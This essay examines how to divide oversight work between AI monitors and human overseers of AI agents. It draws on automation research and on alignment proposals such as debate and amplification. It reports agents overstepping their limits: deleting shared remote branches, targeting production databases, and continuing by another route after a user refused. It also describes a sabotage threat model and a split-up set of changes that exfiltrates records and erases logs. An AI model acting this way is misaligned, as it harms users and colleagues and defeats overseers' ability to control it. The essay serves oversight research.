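# Dividing Work Between AI and Human Overseers So That the Humans Keep Understanding

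## What an overseer has to understand

The overseer of an AI agent is the person responsible for following what the agent does and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person telling it each step. A coding agent, for instance, takes a request in ordinary language, then reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and checks the results until the job appears finished. An overseer in a power station has a job title and special training, but the overseer of an AI agent is often just whoever typed the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concentrates on this double role, in which the same person is trying to get something done and has to judge whether each step towards it is safe.

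Even an agent that was tested before release needs such a person to judge its actions as they happen. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. An amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

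AI agents produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than any human overseer can read them. One remedy is to have AI do part of the supervision too. Whether that helps depends on what an overseer needs to know and how people learn it.

### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call the relevant knowledge "situation awareness". The standard definition, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley first set out in 1988, divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation that matter, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

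Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, taken from an AI company's internal log, that includes an example of each. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code that someone can work on without affecting the main version. Local branches are on the user's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that a team usually shares. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

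At the first level of awareness, an overseer notices that the command deletes branches on the server. This is easy to miss because the command is one line among many and looks much like its harmless local version. At the second level, the overseer understands that the user may have wanted only their own machine tidied, in which case the agent is doing a different task from the one it was given. At the third level, the overseer foresees that a colleague with unfinished work on one of those branches will find it gone and may be unable to recover it.

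The second and third levels draw on facts that are not in the command, such as what the user wanted and the context that makes an action right or harmful. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was valid, but whether it did harm depended on whose job it was. The log also records attempts to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a production database, the live one that a service depends on. The same command would have been routine on a test copy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that people have long had to approve security prompts they could not fully evaluate, and that agents make this harder because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

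Sometimes an overseer cannot even tell from the command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking to run a setup script. The prompt looks ordinary, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A list of permitted actions cannot replace knowledge of intent either. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside every permission boundary. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another route, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

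### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of how automation threatens this kind of knowledge. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it fails.

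Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, but after months of watching the automation, they may send it swinging around the target as a beginner would. This makes the fault harder to diagnose, because an odd reading could come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so an out-of-practice operator has to take over when the work requires more skill than average.

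Taking over also requires knowledge, which Bainbridge divides into two kinds. The first is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by applying it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The second is a running picture of the current state of the process. It consists more of conclusions the operator has drawn from readings than of the readings themselves, and it takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm has not had that time.

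Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The person monitoring it can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and where human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear why that person's opinion should override the computer's.

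Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process. So the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

This argument is assembled from earlier studies, and not all of it transfers to coding agents. A refinery keeps running while the operator thinks, whereas a user can usually pause an agent between steps. Fine motor timing hardly matters, and lost minutes matter less. Bainbridge allowed for this, noting that the straightforward answer is to shut down where that is simple and cheap. The points about knowledge transfer better. Pausing helps only an overseer who already suspects that something is wrong, and an agent can delete a branch before anyone has thought about it. Forty years later, Endsley (2023),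 in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, judged that the original difficulties apply equally to AI and added new ones. Systems that learn from data are opaque even to their developers, and their behaviour can change over time, so an overseer's understanding of them is harder to form and may go out of date.

### How supervision fails

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have only watched automation work are worse at noticing when it fails and taking over. Endsley traces this to a loss of situation awareness, which researchers have also measured in simulators, and names as causes poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and being less mentally engaged when watching than when doing. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation there is and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when it fails. One review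 that Endsley cites found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing. These accidents show that the problem is real and sometimes fatal, but the count does not measure how many accidents the same automation prevented.

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's wrong output in cases where the person would have judged better alone. The definition excludes errors the person could never have caught alone, because those reflect a limit of ability that more scepticism will not fix. Over-reliance is closely related to what psychologists call automation bias, the term that Article 14 uses. It can happen even when all the relevant facts are on the overseer's screen. According to Endsley, people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree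 with it, so they do not reach an independent view. If a second AI system supports overseers, they can over-rely on its summaries and verdicts too.

Approval fatigue, as Anthropic describes it, sets in when people have seen so many permission prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A permission prompt is an agent's request that a person approve one specific action before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. A high approval rate is not enough to demonstrate it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands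 that a fully attentive person would also approve. Frequent approval is not good evidence of trust either, since *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Some users give up on prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines, users had let the agent act without asking, and the paper explains that they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

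### Two claims about routine work

Operators fall out of the loop when they have too little to do, while users get approval fatigue when they have too much. The two problems seem to call for opposite treatment, and they reflect two claims about what routine work does for the person doing it.

The first claim is that when an AI takes over routine work, the overseer has more attention for understanding. Adams and Pew's *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* gives this a theoretical basis. It argues that maintaining awareness is mental work that competes for resources with the task in hand. An airline pilot, for example, must navigate and control the aircraft while keeping track of up to 400 gauges. On this view, an overseer who no longer has to approve every trivial edit can ask what the user meant by "old branches" and find out who else uses the server.

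The second claim is that the routine work itself produced the understanding. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at while controlling the process, but may be poor at noticing changes in others. Bainbridge also cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have had to process its meaning, and wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so clear that it required no thought. A programmer who reads through an agent's routine changes may learn which settings point to the live database and which kinds of request the agent tends to misread. Skipping that reading gives the programmer more time to think about the agent's work, but less knowledge to use in doing so.

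The early evidence was mixed. In one study that Bainbridge describes, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. They reported more planning when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, and the study's explanation was that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. In another study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Endsley takes a similar view of cars. Drivers using an autopilot are sometimes more aware, because they have more chance to look around, and sometimes less aware, because they are complacent and poorly engaged.

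People are also bad at judging their own awareness. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. An overseer's report that AI help has left them better informed is therefore weak evidence that it has. A better test is to ask them what the agent is doing, or to plant an error and see whether they catch it.

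Each claim also depends on an assumption that could be false. Freed attention helps only if the overseer directs it to the agent, and Endsley notes that people relieved by automation often let their minds wander or take up another task. Routine work is worth keeping only if the overseer learns something from it. An overseer may learn a good deal about the project by working out why a test failed, but probably learns nothing from approving the two-hundredth request to read a file. Both claims can therefore be true of different tasks, and choosing what to hand over requires a way to distinguish gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

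## Theories of dividing work between people and machines

In human-factors research, "function allocation" means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Researchers have argued over how to do this since 1951, mostly for aircraft, control rooms and robots. Three of their theories lead to different advice about overseeing an AI agent, and an invented case makes the differences easier to see.

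A company has an agent move the billing records of 40,000 customers from an old database to a new system. The agent copies the records in batches, converts them to the new format and finally deletes the old database and its backups. A few hundred customers have negotiated discounts, which sales staff typed into a notes box because the old system had no field for them. The agent copies the discounts across only as notes, so next month those customers will get bills that are too high. This is a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks, because every customer and every past invoice arrives and the totals match.

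The person overseeing the migration has roughly eight things to do:

1. State the goal and its limits.
2. Read the agent's logs.
3. Compare record counts and totals in the two systems.
4. Work out the cause of anything odd.
5. Check single commands before they run.
6. Judge the plan as a whole.
7. Approve the deletion of the old database, which nobody can undo.
8. Pause the agent, or restore a batch, when something goes wrong.

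A second AI system, here called the monitor, could in principle take over any of them.

### Fitts's list

The oldest theory comes from *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contains eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the time, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. People appeared to be better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things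 at once. Taken literally, the list implies that each task should go to whichever does it better.

In the billing case, a designer following this rule would give the monitor the logs, the totals and the individual commands, because that work is repetitive. The person would keep the goal, the odd cases, the plan and the deletion. This division is a sensible start, but it has two weaknesses.

One problem is that the human column keeps shrinking. Fitts and his colleagues wrote that nobody had yet built a machine that could reason inductively, and that they could not foresee what machines would do in future. Today's AI agents can improvise around a failed command or criticise a plan. Each such improvement moves another task to the machine, and nothing in the rule stops this before the overseer has nothing left to do. A 1963 paper by Jordan, quoted by De Winter and Dodou, argued that people become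 replaceable to the extent that they are comparable to machines. Fitts had made much the same point in 1962, writing that if we cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows how little psychology we know. By then he considered the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) addresses the other weakness. Its title plays on a nickname for such lists, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argue that designers cannot replace a person with a machine at one task and leave the rest unchanged, because automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. An overseer who reads the migration logs personally passes several hundred lines recording that a note was copied, and may at some point open one of the notes and find a discount. An overseer who instead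 receives the monitor's report that 40,000 of 40,000 records have moved never sees those lines. Both must later approve the deletion. On Fitts's list, that approval is the same task for both, an exercise of judgement, but the second overseer has much less information to base it on.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory meant to explain how designers have already allocated work. They assess it against six criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. The eleven statements do not contradict one another, anyone can understand them, and they fit what designers have automated in aviation, robotics and cars, which is mostly routine work. Designers cannot use theories that stress teamwork to decide whether to automate a given function, and those theories are hard to test.

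De Winter and Dodou also point out that the 1951 report was more thoughtful than its list suggests. The report gave much the same warnings about monitoring, manual takeover and lost skill as Bainbridge did three decades later, and it called for operators to have active roles.

The list accurately describes what people tend to automate. That makes it a weak guide for the billing company, because designers can make the same choice repeatedly and still leave operators unable to supervise the result. The report's warnings don't help either, because none of them appear in the eleven statements. But the complaint about the list's rivals is fair. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of "who does what" with how to make people and automation get along together, and a manager who accepts this still has to decide who reads the logs.

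### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) accepts that automation changes human activity, but still offers a basis for choosing what to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

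The best-known scale of levels has ten steps and covers the choice of action. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the original version in 1978. At the first step the computer offers no help. Over the next three it lists the options, narrows them to a few, and then suggests one. At the fifth it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which is how a permission prompt works. At the sixth it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. From the seventh step on it acts first and is less and less required to inform anyone. At the tenth it decides everything and ignores the person. Experimenters often combine stage and level into one measure, the degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over a later stage or does more within a stage.

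Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers judge each division of work first by its effects on human performance, such as workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

An agent complicates the model because it already works at all four stages. It reads the old database, works out a conversion, picks commands and runs them. Overseeing the agent is a separate job with its own four stages, which cover seven of the eight oversight tasks. Reading logs and comparing totals is gathering information. Finding the cause of an oddity is analysis. Checking a command, judging the plan and approving the deletion all end in a choice, and pausing the agent or restoring a batch carries a choice out. Stating the goal does not fit, because the model applies only once somebody knows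 what the system is for. The goal matters a great deal in the billing case, because an agent asked to "move all the records" can succeed and still overcharge several hundred people. A test of the result will reveal the missing discounts if the overseer instead asks that every customer's next bill be the same in both systems.

The main advantage over Fitts's list is that a designer can split a task. Checking a command means finding out which records it touches, working out what it would do to them and deciding whether to allow it. The monitor could do only the first part and show the overseer the affected records. It could also recommend whether to allow the command, or make that decision itself. These arrangements leave the overseer with very different amounts of understanding, and a rule about who is better at checking commands does not distinguish between them.

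Gathering information can include analyzing it, however. A monitor that condenses 40,000 log lines into "all batches completed" has already filtered them by importance, so an overseer who meant to delegate only the reading has also delegated some of the analysis. Similarly, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that in research teams, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives others see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

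Some researchers also doubt how well the model describes real operators. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may fail to describe behaviour in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. They welcome Kaber's proposal to consider teamwork and trust as well as information processing. Researchers have tested the stages mostly in simulators, where tasks are simpler than running a plant.

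### Interdependence

A third group of researchers starts from what people and machines need from each other while they work. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, argue that joint activity depends on each party being able to predict the other's attitudes and actions. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turn this idea into a design method for robots. They object that allocation leaves out coordination. Once a designer has divided a job and assigned each part, the plan treats the parts as independent, though in most shared work they still affect one another.

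Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies from soft ones. A hard dependency exists when one party lacks something the job requires. The billing agent, for example, cannot know that a salesperson meant a scribbled "15% until 2028" as a binding promise. A soft dependency exists when a party could do the job alone but would do it better with help, such as a progress report, a warning or a remark about something unexpected. In their experience, great teams differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

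Help also creates new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog needs a way to control where the dog goes, and an overseer who relies on a monitor to read the logs needs a way to find out what the monitor leaves out.

The method has three requirements, and each has a counterpart in the migration:

- **Observability** means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible to the other. The agent would list every kind of record that has no proper place in the new system.
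- **Predictability** means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning its own. The agent would state beforehand what it does with records that do not fit, and then do it.
- **Directability** means that each party can influence what the other does. The overseer could tell the agent to set aside every customer with a percentage in the notes and carry on with the rest.

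To find out where these are needed, a designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each one takes. The designer then uses colours to rate how well the performer could do each subtask alone: green for fully, yellow for less than reliably, orange for only in part and red for not at all. A second colour rates what a supporting team member could add: green for a gain in efficiency, yellow for a gain in reliability, orange for help the performer cannot do without and red for nothing. The designer then swaps the roles and repeats the ratings. For copying invoices, the agent would be green and the overseer could add little. For interpreting the notes, both would be orange, since the agent needs what the sales staff know. A designer who rated "copy the records" as a single task would probably mark it green and miss the agent's need for help, so the results depend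 heavily on how finely the designer divides the work.

Johnson and colleagues cite as evidence a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of scientists working remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists often could not tell why the robot had made a decision. Stubbs and colleagues concluded that seeing the robot carry out commands would have given the scientists the context to sort out problems. Johnson and colleagues also present their own results from a robotics competition with 26 teams. The competition compared whole systems built by different people, so the results cannot show how much of a team's performance came from its design method.

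An obvious drawback of the interdependence view is that coordination takes attention. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and they aim for enough observability, predictability and directability rather than as much as possible. But they do not directly address how to limit the demands of joint activity, which is one of the ten challenges for human-machine teamwork that Klein and others had set out.

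### Where the theories disagree

The table applies each theory to the migration. None of the theorists had AI agents of this kind in mind, and they might well place some tasks differently.

| Oversight task | Stage | Fitts's list | Four stages | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal | Before the first stage | Person | Not covered | Person, with the agent asking about gaps |
| Read the logs | Gathering | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor, with exceptions and originals open to the person |
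| Compare totals | Gathering | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor, showing what it compared |
| Explain oddities | Analysis | Person | Monitor, if reliable | Both, since each knows different facts |
| Check single commands | Choice | Monitor | Monitor if the action is reversible | Monitor, warning the person about unusual ones |
| Judge the plan | Choice | Person | Person, perhaps with AI suggestions | Both, before and during the work |
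| Approve the deletion | Choice | Person | Person | Person, with the means to question it |
| Pause or restore | Carrying out | Monitor, for speed | Monitor, once someone has decided | Either party, with a way to redirect the agent |

The theories differ most over who should explain oddities. Fitts's list assigns this to the person because it takes judgement, though this reason weakens as AI judgement improves. The four-stage model allows a high level of automation for this task if the monitor is reliable. But explaining the discounts takes more than reliably finding patterns. A monitor could notice that 300 notes contain a percentage sign, and a person in sales could explain why. Together they would reach the answer faster than either would alone, and the overseer would also learn something about the company's billing.

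All three columns give the deletion to the person, but Zheng and colleagues explain why that agreement may not mean much. They separate who performs an activity from who has authority over it, and suggest stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. Human approval is substantive, they argue, only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for an outcome they could not control. An overseer who knows only that 40,000 of 40,000 records arrived has the authority to refuse the deletion but no reason to use it, so keeping the final approval in human hands achieves little if the company delegates all the work that would inform it.

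### An attention budget

None of the three theories sets a limit on the overseer's time, and a made-up example shows why they should. Suppose the overseer has 60 minutes and the migration calls for 120 checks, which leaves 30 seconds per check if the time is divided evenly. If the monitor takes over 110 checks, the overseer has six minutes for each of the other ten. That is enough time to open a dozen customer notes or phone someone in sales, neither of which fits into 30 seconds.

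Each of those ten checks gets six minutes only if the overseer spends all the saved time on them. The 110 delegated checks used to take 55 minutes. If the overseer spends half of that time on email, each remaining check gets three and a quarter minutes. If the overseer spends all of it on email, each gets 30 seconds, as before, and no person has looked at the other 110. Supervising the monitor for ten seconds on each of its 110 verdicts also takes more than 18 minutes, which reduces the six minutes per check to a little over four.

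The choice of the ten checks matters too. A monitor that ranks commands by how dangerous they look would pass the deletion to the overseer but check the copying of notes itself, because copying looks harmless. The overseer would then spend six careful minutes on the deletion without knowing about the discounts. The budget also counts every overseer's minutes equally, but an overseer who has read some ordinary records will probably get more out of six minutes than one who has read none.

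### Rationing attention and setting conditions in advance

Some accounts from 2026 start from the limit on human attention. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that people can no longer control software by issuing commands when agents run continuously for hours or days. One person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds, so overseers have to decide which agents and behaviours to scrutinise. Foster wants explicit escalation policies, meaning criteria for when an agent should stop and ask. These have to balance the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk of an irreversible mistake.

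Foster would also take some checks away from both the person and the agent. A small, trusted mechanism outside the agent can block an action that must never happen unless some condition is met. The billing company could set the old database's permissions so that nothing can delete it without a manager's key. Nobody would then have to watch the command stream for an early deletion, and the overseer would lose little understanding by not watching. Escalation is harder because, as Foster notes, the agent itself may have to judge when to escalate. An agent that has misread the notes field will not raise the matter, and routing cases by an AI's confidence has the same problem.

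In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) conclude that a supervisor's main work is increasingly to plan the task and teach it to the machine beforehand, and to learn from the result afterwards. These are three of Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor, and the other two are monitoring and intervening. Monitoring is the hardest of the five to keep up, and reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent.

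Their tool for this is a "normative agenda", a written and revisable statement of the conditions under which the agent works. It has four kinds of content. For the billing company, the purpose might be that every customer's next bill is the same in both systems. The authorisation boundaries would let the agent read the old database but not change it. The considerations, which guide the agent when no rule covers a case, would include the company's duty to honour negotiated terms. The escalation triggers would include any deletion and any information that has no matching field. The second trigger would bring the discounts to a person's attention without anyone reading 40,000 log lines.

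Baum and colleagues also describe a type of error that people miss when they check each action separately. For example, an agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence and declines meetings, each time for a good reason. Over a week, it refuses mostly students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice, although the leader cares about mentoring. No single refusal is wrong, so asking the leader to approve each one would not help. The leader has to tell the agent beforehand that mentoring matters, or notice the pattern afterwards.

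The proposal is a philosophical argument, and Baum and colleagues present no experiment on whether people write good agendas. They accept that nobody can list every relevant consideration at the start. The overseer writes down what they can, inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and repeats the process, while the triggers bring them in during the work. The approach therefore depends on how well the overseer knows the setting. Someone can write "honour negotiated terms" only if they know that such terms exist, and inspecting earlier runs is one way to find out. If the company also gives that inspection to the monitor, the overseer will know less when writing the next agenda.

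## Alignment proposals and what they leave to the human

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, came to the question of how to divide work between AI and humans through a problem in training. Developers often train a model by having people rate its outputs and rewarding it for outputs like those they rated highly. This method fails when an output is too long or too technical for a person to rate. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, covers methods that use AI to help people supervise systems whose work they could not judge well unaided.

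Recursive reward modeling, iterated amplification and debate, three of the main proposals, date from 2018. AI-written critiques are a simpler, related approach. All four divide the judging between AI and a person, so they can be read as function allocations, although researchers designed them more for training than for overseeing an agent at work. A person's judgements in training shape how the agent behaves later, but that person is usually absent when the agent acts.

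### Building a judgement out of smaller ones

A reward model learns from a person's feedback to predict how that person would rate new behaviour, and then supplies the reward while an agent trains. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes doing this recursively. The user first trains an agent on a task narrow enough to judge without help. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent with a harder task, by summarising, looking up background or solving sub-problems. The user's ratings train the second agent, which helps evaluate a third, and so on.

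The paper's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rating its work unaided would mean reading every book to the end. Instead, assistants summarise the plot and character development, check the spelling and assess the flow of the prose, and the user combines their reports into a rating. The user still decides what makes a good novel but may have read very little of the one being rated. According to the paper, as the agents improve, the user does a smaller and smaller part of the evaluation and leaves more details to systems they have come to trust.

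The split also has to cover every aspect of the result, because the new agent may optimise an unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. In the billing migration, an evaluation divided into completeness, totals and speed would not have caught the missing discounts. The suggested remedy is to have one agent propose the division and another criticise its omissions. It was an open question whether small mistakes by the assistants grow into larger ones at higher levels.

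Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, introduced, divides up the question itself. It is close to "factored cognition", which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. One cycle goes like this:

1. A person receives a question and picks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
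2. A copy of the AI answers the subquestion.
3. After several such rounds, the person combines the subanswers into an answer.
4. A second model learns to imitate the person's choices, so that the person does not have to repeat them for every question.
5. The AI trains on the resulting answers until it can give them directly, and the cycle starts again with a slightly better AI.

Someone comparing two designs for a public transit system might ask an AI for the costs, likely usage and risks of each, then decide how much each consideration should count. The person's values enter through that weighing. They don't need to read all of a hundred-page design document, only small parts of it as needed. Christiano and colleagues hope that questions can be split until each subquestion depends only on isolated facts. Once the AI is good enough, it might choose the subquestions too.

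The paper's experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the person. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The paper says these experiments do not show whether people can split up real tasks. Seven years later, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, still listed amplification and recursive reward modeling among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

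### Setting one AI against another

With AI-written critiques, one model produces an output, such as a piece of code, and a second model lists its faults. The person decides which faults are real and how good the output is. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes this kind of help for people who rate AI outputs, with a fact-checking assistant as the test case. The person can in principle read the whole output, but the critique influences where they look, and they may well miss a fault that it leaves out. The best-known test had mixed results. According to Jain and colleagues, a model called CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

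A critique can itself be wrong in ways its reader cannot detect. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, therefore proposed letting another AI attack the critique, and so on until the dispute reaches something a person can judge. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

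Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where someone should go on holiday, and a judge will decide between them. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has now heard one line of argument, and nothing about beaches, prices or other destinations such as Hawaii. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go. The best first move depends on a huge tree of possible continuations, but a single game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree, and a novice can count the score at the end.

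"AI safety via debate" relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as an empirical matter that could differ from one setting to another. If the claim holds, the judge needs to see very little of the case. When a question or answer is too large to show, such as a 100-page report, the agents reveal only the passages that matter to their dispute. A model that predicts human verdicts could judge most of the debates in place of a person. After training, the agent can answer without a debate, so the user may see none of the argument.

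Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read in an idealised version of debate. Alice writes out every step of a computation. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then that step's two inputs and the result Alice claimed for it. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps.

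This saves a lot of attention, but it assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, the judge never makes a mistake, and everyone knows from the start exactly which function they are computing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the assumption of a faultless judge. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. No such guarantee covers a badly posed question. If the billing company asks whether all the records moved, an honest Alice wins by answering "yes", and the discounts never come up.

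### What tests of debate have found

The judge in the 2018 paper's first experiment was a machine classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to choose the pixels. Results with arguments in ordinary language have been less consistent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts in early studies. In later studies, when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not, debate beat "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. When debaters lacked that advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

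Carro and colleagues then ran their own tests on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, collecting 507 human judgements. By design, roughly half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

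Guessing would score 50%, so some of the improvement may come from judges who dropped a false belief without acquiring a true one. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group and had more room to improve. In the test most relevant to an overseer's understanding, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference was far from statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the judges had learned something they could use on other questions.

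AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This complicates plans in which a model imitating human judges handles most of the debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

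Even a good judging procedure would be only part of an argument that an agent is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work. The argument that it won't rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, this skill makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The last claim would fail for the billing migration, where one wrong deletion destroys both the old records and the backups.

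### A purpose spread across the pieces

The main objection to dividing up judgement is that someone who judges only fragments may never see a purpose that is visible only when they are put together. Suppose an agent makes five changes to a company's systems, and a different reviewer checks each one. The agent creates an account for nightly backups, gives that account access to customer records, adds an outside storage address to the list of backup destinations, shortens how long the company keeps its access logs, and schedules the first backup. Each change is routine, but together they send the customer records out of the company and erase the evidence. The agent need not be malicious, just as the assistant that Baum and colleagues imagine had no plan to shut students out of a professor's diary.

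Recursive reward modeling and amplification can partly address this problem by letting the person at the top ask what the five changes make possible in combination. An assistant can suggest this question if the person does not think of it. This works if somebody suspects that the combination matters. It also requires at least one participant, human or AI, to look at all five changes together, which limits how far the work can be split.

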